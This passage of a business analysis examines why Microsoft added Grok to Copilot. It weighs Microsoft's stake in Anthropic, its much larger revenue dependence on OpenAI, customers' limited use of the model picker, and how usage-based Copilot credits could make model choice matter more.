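Microsoft also has a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Its stake in the company produced a gain of $3.2 billion in the June quarter, which added 33 cents to earnings per share, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Grok may be a precaution against relying too heavily on Anthropic, which could explain why Microsoft wanted a third supplier.

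The evidence from the summer mostly suggests that Microsoft was not simply replacing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 became the preferred model even in Cowork. Anthropic's models have become essential to some of what Copilot does, but GPT is at least as important to the product as a whole.

Microsoft has come to depend on Anthropic, but it still depends much more on OpenAI. It pays Anthropic about $2 billion a year for models used in Copilot, while its revenue from OpenAI is running at about $40 billion a year. It could respond to a sharp price rise from Anthropic by moving work to GPT and accepting some loss of quality, but if OpenAI stopped buying computing, Microsoft would have to replace more than a tenth of its revenue.

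### A menu that few customers use

The least flattering explanation is that Grok adds an option to the model picker and changes little else. Most Office users leave the picker on Auto, and only a small group of customers can select Grok. Even developers, who choose models more deliberately, may mostly use a few suppliers. Nadella told investors in July that Foundry offered more than 11,000 models, and that the number of customers building with several providers' models had grown fivefold since January. But the example he gave, the clothing company Levi Strauss, was using models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

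This explanation fits Grok's position in December best, although there are no usage figures to test it. Offering many models has some value even if customers never switch, because Microsoft can tell them they aren't tied to one AI company.

Grok may not remain an optional extra, since Claude also began as one. But Microsoft had seen Claude do better than GPT at specific office tasks, and it has not publicly identified any such task for Grok.

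Changes in Copilot pricing could also make the model picker matter more. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits, which pay for some AI features by use, grew more than 75% in the September quarter. If Microsoft charged fewer credits for work done by cheaper models, customers would have a reason to compare models. Grok would then have to compete with OpenAI's cheaper models and Microsoft's own.
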